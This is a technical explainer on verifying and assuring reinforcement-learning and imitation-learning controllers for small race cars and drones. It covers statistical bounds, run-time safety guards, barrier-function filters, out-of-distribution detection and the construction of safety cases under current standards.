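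The PAC-Bayes bound can be computed from the same environments that trained the policy, so the engineer does not have to set any aside, but it is looser than a bound from held-out tests. To show at 99% confidence that the crash rate is below 1%, the formula needs about 105,000 environments even with no training crashes. A sharper version needs about 1,900, and an ordinary test on held-out environments needs 459 clean runs. PAC-Bayes control is therefore most useful when environments are scarce, for example scans of real buildings. A policy trained by imitation on other environments can supply P₀, which keeps KL small if reinforcement learning then changes the policy only slightly.

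*Conformal prediction* bounds an error instead of an average cost. For a race car, the procedure could be:

1. Choose a score for each run, such as the largest gap between the car's predicted and actual position.
2. Record the scores of n calibration runs that played no part in building the predictor.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Keep the planned path at least q away from the walls.

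If the next run comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration runs, the 95% bound is the 95th smallest score and the 99% bound is the largest. With fewer runs, there is no finite 99% bound.

The 95% rate is an average over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 99 runs, the true rate is typically within about two percentage points of 95%. The score also has to cover the whole run, because a bound that holds for 95% of individual steps would allow about 57 violations on a lap of 1,150 steps.

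Both methods lose their guarantee without warning when conditions leave the sampled distribution. If the sideways errors in the calibration runs follow a bell curve and a higher speed doubles them all, the 95% bound holds for only 67% of runs. For PAC-Bayes control, if one run in ten takes place on a kind of floor not in the sample, the crash rate can exceed the bound by up to ten percentage points.

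Statistical bounds can also fill gaps in a proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses error bounds that change with the vehicle's state. In a hallway with one shiny corner, these bounds could account for large laser errors at the corner without assuming them everywhere. But the calibration runs would have to take place in a hallway with such corners.

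### Handing control to a trusted controller

Run-time assurance does not require a proof about the learned policy. In its classic form, the *simplex architecture*, an unverified controller runs the system until a monitor detects danger and hands control to a trusted controller. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) requires both the safety controller and the switching logic to be verified.

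Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, built such a guard for the F1TENTH car. It goes through these steps 20 times a second:

1. The learned policy proposes a steering angle.
2. The monitor computes the states that the car can reach in the next second if the steering and speed settings stay fixed. It represents them as a chain of boxes.
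3. The monitor checks whether a box overlaps a wall or a cone on a known map. An overlap may only mean that the boxes are too coarse, so it repeats the calculation with smaller time steps while there is time, normally up to 25 ms.
4. If the overlap remains, a gap-following controller takes over the steering.
5. The learned policy gets control back once its proposals have been safe for 25 consecutive periods, or 1.25 seconds. This prevents rapid switching back and forth.

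The group chose one second because the real car can stop within that time at speeds below 1.5 m/s.

Musau and colleagues acknowledge that this guard does not guarantee safety. They did not verify the gap follower, and the car can reach a state from which every manoeuvre ends in a collision. In 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute each, the guarded cars collided 93 times. The group describes this as a 93.5% success rate in preventing unsafe behaviour, but that figure includes runs in which the policy would not have crashed even without the guard, and the paper reports no unguarded runs for comparison.

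A longer lookahead horizon eliminated the 53 collisions with imitation policies at 1.5 m/s. The group attributes the need for a longer horizon to friction in the simulator, but the speed may also have been wrong. They write that a car can complete two laps in roughly a minute at 1 m/s, but if the track is Porto, this would take nearly 2 m/s. The earlier F1TENTH study had the same factor-of-two discrepancy, and a car at twice the stated speed would need more than a second to stop.

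A monitor can check whether the backup controller could still save the vehicle, rather than predict where the learned policy's command leads. Llanes, Abate and Coogan (2022) compute the reachable set under the backup controller and require it to end up inside a region already proved safe, such as standing still clear of a wall. This lets the learned policy keep control for longer. Suppose a car drives straight at a wall at 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and brakes that can slow it by 3 m/s². A monitor that assumes a fixed command for one second intervenes 1.5 m from the wall. A backup that brakes needs 0.68 m to stop, so a monitor that checks the backup can wait until about 0.75 m, which allows for one more 50 ms period under the policy.

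### Limiting commands with a barrier function

A *control barrier function* corrects commands gradually instead of switching controllers. The engineer defines a function h of the state that is positive or zero when the vehicle is safe. At every safe state, there must be a possible command u for which

$$\dot h(x,u)\ \ge\ -\gamma\,h(x),\qquad \gamma>0.$$

So h may fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero, and it never becomes negative. The filter then picks the command closest to the learned policy's that meets the condition:

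$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_\pi\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma h(x).$$

Take a car at distance d from a wall, approaching at speed v, whose brakes can slow it by at most b. Distance alone is a poor choice for h, because a fast car may be unable to stop in the space left. Subtracting the braking distance fixes this:

$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2b},\qquad \dot h=-v-\frac{v\,a}{b},$$

where a is the acceleration, negative when braking. Putting these into the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

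$$a\ \le\ b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right).$$

For v = 1.5 m/s and b = 3 m/s², the braking distance is 0.375 m, and the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration, γ = 1 | Highest acceleration, γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.625 m | 0.25 m/s² | 13.25 m/s² (no practical limit) |
| 1 m | 0.625 m | −1.75 m/s² | 3.25 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 0.125 m | −2.75 m/s² | −1.75 m/s² |
| 0.375 m | 0 | −3 m/s² | −3 m/s² |

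A small γ makes the car brake early and gently, while a large γ does not override the policy until late and then relies on nearly full braking.

The guarantee depends on the assumed braking deceleration b. If a dusty floor reduces the braking to 2 m/s², a car that reaches h = 0 at 1.5 m/s hits the wall at about 0.87 m/s. A delay of 0.2 s has a similar effect, because the car travels 0.3 m before the brakes act. The engineer should therefore use a low estimate of b and subtract the distance travelled during the delay from h.

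The measured distance can also be wrong. If a shiny wall causes a laser reading of 5 m of free space, the filter allows the car to accelerate towards the wall. The guard of Musau and colleagues avoids this fault because it compares the car's estimated position with a map, but it cannot react to a cone that is missing from the map.

Finding a valid h by hand is hard for a car that slides. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a network to approximate one, and its test problems include a seven-variable F1TENTH car. It also applies this kind of filter, with γ = 1, to an imitation policy that copied a model predictive controller. A learned h contains errors, so an engineer has to verify it before relying on the filter.

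### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

None of these guards checks whether the policy is in conditions it trained on. A guard could measure how far the current sensor reading is from the training data, for example with the Mahalanobis distance, and hand over control when that distance exceeds a threshold. If the nine laser distances followed a normal distribution in training, a threshold of 27.9 on the squared distance (5.3 before squaring) would flag one in 1,000 readings from familiar conditions, or about one false alarm per 1,150-step lap.

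Such a detector can use only the information in its inputs, and the nine distances can miss both a cone and a change of speed. The engineer can detect changes in the vehicle itself by comparing its predicted and measured motion. A car with 0.33 m between its axles that steers 20 degrees at 1.5 m/s should turn 4.7 degrees in 50 ms. If the inertial sensor measures only 3 degrees, the tyres are probably sliding.

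Another option is to train several policies on the same data and hand over control when they disagree. This fails if the policies share a weakness. In the tests by Hamilton and colleagues, both cloned policies crashed at about the same cone, so comparing their commands might have given no warning.

Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, turn disagreement into a guarantee for cloned policies when the vehicle or its surroundings respond differently than in training. They need labelled expert runs from the training environment and recordings of the same expert in the new environment, without its commands. Their method works as follows:

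1. Find all policies in the chosen class that reproduce the labelled runs exactly, and pick one to drive.
2. Use the recordings from the new environment to choose a small set of the others as *validators*.
3. Drive until a validator would choose a different action from the driver, then stop.

The expert is one of the policies that fit the data, so the aim is to stop before the driver first departs from the expert. A few validators are enough. If the expert and 20 validators are drawn at random from the same pool, each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the driver, so the expert disagrees before any validator does in at most one run in 21. Goel and colleagues show how to choose validators that work whichever policy in the pool is the expert.

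The policy can fail by stopping unnecessarily in the training environment, or by doing worse than the expert in the new one before it stops. With n runs from each environment and a set Π of candidate policies, both errors shrink roughly as √(log|Π|/n). They don't grow with the length of the run if its total cost is limited, as when a crash counts once. If log|Π| is 10, both errors are about 0.1 with 1,000 runs from each environment and about 0.01 with 100,000, ignoring constants. Ordinary cloning without a change of environment reaches 0.01 with about 1,000 runs.

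Exact agreement is too strict for policies that output probabilities, because two such policies may differ slightly at every step. For such policies, Goel and colleagues add up the differences along the run and stop when the total reaches a limit.

The main practical difficulty is the need for recordings from the new environment. Goel and colleagues have in mind cases such as dashcam footage from a new city, which shows expert driving but not the steering commands. On a racetrack, anyone who can run the expert can usually record its commands too and train on them. The guarantee also applies only until the policy stops. A slow car can then brake in its lane, but a drone needs another controller to hover or land it.

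### Training an imitation policy to keep its distance

The guards described so far leave the policy unchanged. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, use two layers to reduce departures from the expert's behaviour. The imitation layer copies both the expert's actions and how they change with the state, so the policy can learn how to steer back to the expert's path even if the expert never strays from it. Below it, an adaptive controller compares predicted and measured motion and adds a correction to cancel disturbances.

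Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, add safety to the training of the imitation layer. At each recorded state, they consider every distribution of next states within a distance ρ of the predicted one, and penalise the policy if the worst of these is too risky. For a flat boundary, the policy avoids the penalty if its predicted next state is at least

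$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\delta/n_c}}$$

away from the boundary, where δ is the accepted risk and n_c the number of boundaries. With two boundaries and a 5% risk, that is about 6.3ρ, so an uncertainty of 2 cm requires 13 cm of clearance.

In a test of the method, a simulated drone copied an expert flying a circle of radius 0.8 m. The forbidden regions began exactly at the edge of the circle, so the expert had no safety margin. Simpler versions of the method entered these regions, and plain imitation did so even without disturbances. The full method followed the circle closely where it was safe and moved inside it near the forbidden regions. The resulting policy was more careful than its expert, which ordinary cloning does not aim for.

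The evidence is limited to plots of simulated flights, with no count of violations. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan chose ρ by trial, and the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. The method also requires a calculation of how the expert's action changes with the state, which is easy when the expert is a program but not when it is a human driver. For these reasons, a vehicle trained this way still needs a run-time guard.

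### A cautious clone and a fast policy under the same guard

Musau and colleagues tested their guard with four policies: two clones of a driver that stays in the middle of the track, and two reinforcement-learning policies rewarded for progress. The LiDAR clone and the soft actor-critic (SAC) policy use the same network architecture, with nine distances as input. The vision clone steers from camera images with a network about 340 times as large. The augmented random search (ARS) policy is linear and takes 271 laser distances as input.

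The table gives the average share of the time that each policy kept control. The rest of the time, the gap follower drove.

| Policy | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s (training speed) | 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s with cones | Real car, 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR clone | 99% | 95% | 44% | 61% | 14% |
| Vision clone | 94% | 79% | 53% | 54% | 10% |
| ARS | 69% | 50% | 31% | 46% | 24% |
| SAC | 50% | 11% | 9% | 13% | 10% |

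At the training speed, the guard overrode SAC 89% of the time. Most of these overrides were probably unnecessary, because the SAC policy of Hamilton and colleagues, which used the same network and reward, completed all 30 unguarded runs at that speed without a collision. A policy that cuts corners often points the car at a nearby wall and turns away in time, but the monitor predicts a crash because it assumes that the steering stays fixed for a second.

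A barrier-function filter would also restrict the two kinds of policy differently. Suppose the clearance to the wall serves as h, with γ = 1, and the car can change its heading instantly. At 1 m/s, the filter allows headings of up to 72 degrees towards the wall in the middle of the lane, where the clearance is 0.95 m, but less than 6 degrees at 0.1 m from the wall. It would hardly affect a cautious clone, but it would stop a fast policy from following much of the line that makes it fast.

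Fewer interventions do not mean fewer crashes. The two clones had 53 collisions at 1.5 m/s, more than half of the total. If the 1,440 runs were spread evenly over policies, speeds and other settings, those collisions occurred in 240 runs, while the other 1,200 runs had 40. SAC may have crashed less under the guard because the gap follower was driving 91% of the time.

The real car had no collisions in 80 runs, but the learned policies controlled it for only 9 to 26% of the time on average. Most of the track was less than a metre wide, so almost any steering angle held for a second led to a wall. The collision-free result is therefore mainly evidence about the gap follower. On a real track of the same length, Hamilton and colleagues' single-track clone had driven about four laps per run without a guard or a collision.

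A detector for unfamiliar conditions needs different data for each kind of policy. When a policy is trained by imitation, its training data lie close to the expert's path, so a detector fitted to them reacts early, while the car is still in the middle of the lane and has room to stop. Reinforcement learning data also include states from just before crashes. A detector fitted to all the training data would treat those states as familiar, so the engineer should fit it only to successful runs of the finished policy.

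If a fast policy triggers the guard too often, the engineer can use a monitor that checks the backup controller's options, or train the policy with the guard switched on and a penalty for each intervention. The penalty teaches the policy to stay away from the guard's limits, so it keeps farther from the walls and moves somewhat slower. Either change requires new tests of the policy and the guard together, including the handovers between them.

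## Building the safety case

An engineer with test results and a working guard still has to convince someone such as an employer, insurer or regulator that the vehicle should be allowed to run. The safety case is the document that makes this argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

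### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with one claim about the whole system, the *top claim*. The engineer keeps splitting it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a test report, a proof or an inspection record to support it. The case also states its context, above all the operational design domain, and its assumptions, which the engineer relies on without proof. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or its evidence. A good case lists the defeaters its author could think of and answers them.

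Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through the example of a camera system that detects stop signs. They use the braking distance and the number of frames per sign to derive a requirement that the detector correctly find a sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 m of it. They then translate this into a minimum of 0.90 on a standard score for object detectors. Each translation needs a justification because it can lose part of the original requirement. For example, if engineers pool the frames from all signs, a detector that misses one sign in 20 in every frame could still meet the 95% requirement, and the car would drive through that junction.

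### What the guidance requires of a learned component

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of evidence from the process. Hawkins and colleagues, who developed AMLAS, require the data to be relevant to the domain, complete, accurate and balanced. They also want verification data designed to make the model fail and hidden from the developers, who could otherwise train it to avoid only those failures.

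For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor cable. ISO 21448 builds on it by covering hazards in a system that works as designed, such as a laser scanner that gets no return from a shiny wall. It requires developers to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, including unidentified ones.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements, so it focuses on principles for building a project-specific safety argument. It has a long clause on data sets and a part on deriving requirements for supervised learning, but reinforcement learning does not appear in any heading in its table of contents. It covers only series-production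 road vehicles, so the developer of a small race car or a drone can borrow from it but doesn't have to conform. ISO lists it as due for revision.

UL 4600 is a US standard, built around a safety case, for products that operate without human supervision, including lightweight drones. According to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, its scope includes the effects of biased or incomplete training data, which matter most for imitation learning, and of inaccurate simulation models, which matter most for reinforcement learning. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported that the independent assessor may be an employee of the developer and that conformance earns no special certification, so a buyer should ask for the safety case itself.

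The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, use credible test tools (including simulators), show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor it after deployment. The driving system must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

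The forum adopted identical rules under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals, and a 1998 agreement, whose members do not. WAM reports that the rules take effect roughly one month after adoption, while The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the responsible working party expected January 2027. January is more plausible for the 1958 version, because members of that agreement have six months to object. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists the 1958 version as number 185, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

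### Auditing an imitation policy

An imitation policy comes with a data set and an expert, and an auditor can examine both. The auditor can test the expert alone across the whole domain, and any crash is a fault that the policy may copy. The auditor can also check the data set for gaps. Hawkins and colleagues suggest dividing each factor that varies into a few levels and looking for combinations with no examples.

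For the race car, an engineer might distinguish five positions across the lane, five headings, six kinds of bend and three speeds, which makes 450 combinations. An expert that always drives along the middle of the lane at 1 m/s covers at most six of them. The data set does not specify what the policy should do in the other 444, so two cloned policies with the same training error can act differently there. DAgger or noise injection covers more combinations, and the auditor can count how many.

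The audit can also catch errors that do not show up in the training loss. With noise injection, for example, someone may have stored the disturbed commands instead of the intended ones. The network then learns to reproduce the noise but still has low error on held-out data from the same file, which contains the same mistake.

### Auditing a reinforcement-learning policy

A reinforcement-learning policy has no fixed data set, because its own actions determine the data it learns from. Paterson and colleagues mention one use of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, in a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, but they list reinforcement learning among the methods that AMLAS needs to be extended to cover.

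Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) propose such an extension, AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. AMLAS-RL replaces the three data sets of AMLAS with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers do not see. It applies the four criteria for data to the simulator. The simulator's dynamics must be accurate, its conditions must cover the domain, its sensor readings must match those of the deployed system, and training must revisit states often enough to be balanced.

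An auditor of the race car would need at least these records:

- the simulator's version, and the measurements of grip, delay and steering response behind its settings
- the randomisation ranges, with a reason for each limit
- the code for the reward and for ending a run
- all training runs and seeds, including the failures, and the rule for choosing the final network.

The auditor can also fill in the table of 450 combinations from the states visited during reinforcement learning. A filled cell then shows only that the policy was once in that state, perhaps just before a crash, and not that it learned the right response. This is weaker evidence than a filled cell from an imitation data set, which contains a correct action for each state. Imrie and colleagues point out that safety requirements have to describe whole runs, because nobody knows the safe action for every state in advance.

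### A worked case that stopped a deployment

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle, which they trained with DDPG. The vehicle has to reach a goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers ran 1,000 trials, and the verifiers then ran 500. Another 250 trials started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle.

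| Measure | Limit | Developers' test | Verifiers' test | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The tests near the obstacle failed two requirements, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the training and test plans. This is a good result for the method because it found failures that the ordinary tests had missed.

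However, these passes are weaker evidence than they look. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the true rate could be as low as 58% at 95% confidence. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the group compared it with an average. Even with an average of 15.9 steps, many missions could have exceeded 20. All the tests also ran in the simulator used to train the policy, so agreement among them doesn't rule out an error in the simulator.

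The published formulas also show why an auditor needs the code. The penalty for hitting the obstacle appears as −10, and the reward formula subtracts it, so a collision would add 10 points to the reward. The formal check of the goal requirement uses the label for "collided" instead of "reached the goal". Since the vehicle rarely hit the obstacle, these are probably errors in the write-up.

### The race car at 1.5 times its training speed

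Suppose an engineer wants to claim that the small race car stays collision-free on unseen tracks at up to 1.5 m/s, after training at 1 m/s. No finite test can establish "collision-free", so the top claim needs to limit the probability of a collision instead. It could state that in a ten-lap run on a new track from the domain, at any speed up to 1.5 m/s, the car has at most a 5% probability of touching a wall. That limit may be acceptable in a closed room, but a delivery robot would need a far lower one.

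The domain is an indoor track with a dry, flat floor, matt walls, a lane at least 2 m wide and a stated limit on how sharp the bends can be. It excludes obstacles and junctions because the nine laser distance readings are not enough to handle either.

| Sub-claim | Evidence for an imitation policy | Evidence for a reinforcement-learning policy | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy can handle the sensor readings on new tracks | Coverage of the recordings; expert labels for states the policy reaches | Range of generated tracks; log of states visited | A sharp bend that never occurred in training |
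| The car recovers from errors at 1.5 m/s | Runs in which the engineer pushes the car off its line at each speed | The same runs; randomised speed, delay and grip | The car weaves more widely as speed rises |
| Simulated tests predict the real car | Paired runs in simulation and on the track | The same, plus an audit of the simulator as a source of training data | A real crash in a case that was safe in simulation |
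| The car runs only inside the domain | Track inspection, speed limiter, run-time monitor | The same | A shiny wall that the inspector missed |
| The tested software is what runs on the car | Fixed weights; timing measured on the car's computer | The same | Slower computation on the car |

None of Hamilton and colleagues' four controllers could support this case. The group never tested a new track and the higher speed together, and the single-track clone crashed in more than 5% of its runs even when only one of the two changed. An auditor would also ask for a speed log to find out what 1.5 times the training speed actually means, because the distances in the simulated runs are unexplained.

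If the domain extends to 1.5 m/s, the simplest way to strengthen the safety case is to train the policy at speeds up to that limit too. Imitation learning then needs an expert that can drive safely at 1.5 m/s, whereas reinforcement learning only needs a wider speed range in the simulator. Ordinary tests could then support the claim about speed, because it would concern conditions inside the training distribution.

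The engineer also has to divide the 5% among the sub-claims, for example 2% for crashes that the simulator predicts, 2% for crashes that it misses, and 1% for runs that leave the domain unnoticed. If the evidence supports each part with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold is only guaranteed to be at least 85%. Guaranteeing 95% overall requires about 98.3% for each part, which raises the number of clean runs needed for a 2% limit from 149 to 203.

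Simulating 203 tracks is easy. But to put an upper limit on the crashes that the simulator misses, the engineer needs about as many real tracks, and few teams have that many. The engineer will usually have to settle for a weaker top claim or rely on a guard against those crashes, whichever method trained the policy.

### What reopens the case

Retraining produces new weights, so the tests and proofs for the old weights no longer apply. This holds even when the new training data seem strictly better, as IL-3's failure on the real car showed. Adjusting a setting on site, such as the strength of a residual policy's correction, also invalidates earlier tests and proofs. Audits of the expert, the recordings or the simulator remain valid if those have not changed.

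The safety case does not need to be reopened for a new track if someone measures the lane, the sharpest bend, the floor and the walls and records that they fall within the domain. It does need to be reopened if the track is outside the domain or if the car is modified, because new tyres or a new motor change how the vehicle responds.

The effect of a simulator error on the safety case depends on how the policy was trained. If a clone was trained on recordings from the real car, a wrong friction value undermines only its simulated tests. The same error also undermines the training of a reinforcement-learning policy that learned in the simulator, because the policy may have learned manoeuvres that depend on the wrong value. Mistakes by the expert or errors in the recorded commands would undermine a clone's training in a similar way.

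Experience in use can also undermine a claim in the safety case. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support tool for prostate cancer. Its use revealed hazards that its designers had not identified, so they revisited the hazard analysis. For the race car, the engineer can set a limit in advance, such as one approach within 20 cm of a wall per ten laps, and reopen the case when the car exceeds it. If a policy keeps learning while it drives, its safety case is never settled, because the evidence always comes from earlier weights.

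### Does the policy need assurance, or only its guard?

Some engineers would leave the policy out of the safety argument and assure only the guard. A guard can be small, conventional and provable, and engineers could then retrain the policy freely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers a template for this kind of design, in which a learned element runs under a safety monitor. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a component without machine learning may reduce the assurance burden on the learned one. The guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 applies when engineers allocate safety requirements to the AI, so it would not cover a policy with none.

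The difficulty is that guards fail, and the policy determines how often they have to act. Roughly,

$$\text{crash rate}\approx(\text{takeover rate})\times(\text{chance that a takeover fails})+(\text{rate of crashes the guard does not foresee}).$$

If a guard fails in one takeover out of 100, a policy that needs it twice a lap crashes about every 50 laps, while one that needs it once in 100 laps crashes about every 10,000 laps. The policy therefore affects the first term unless the guard succeeds from every state in which it takes over. Musau and colleagues' guard did not meet this condition, and its collision rate of 6.5% is above the 5% in the race-car claim.

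A guard does not help with the second term, and it may depend on the same sensor as the policy. A collision guard also covers only collisions, but the UN rules require compliance with traffic law, which a car can break by running a red light at an empty intersection.

Assuring only the guard is reasonable for a slow car in a closed room, if there is a proof that the car can always stop in time, even with sensor faults. In most other cases the policy needs its own safety claim, but it can be enough to claim that the policy seldom needs the guard and never puts the vehicle in a state from which the guard cannot recover. The first part can be supported with fairly little testing, because takeovers are much more common than crashes. The second part is harder to support, especially for a drone, which cannot simply stop.
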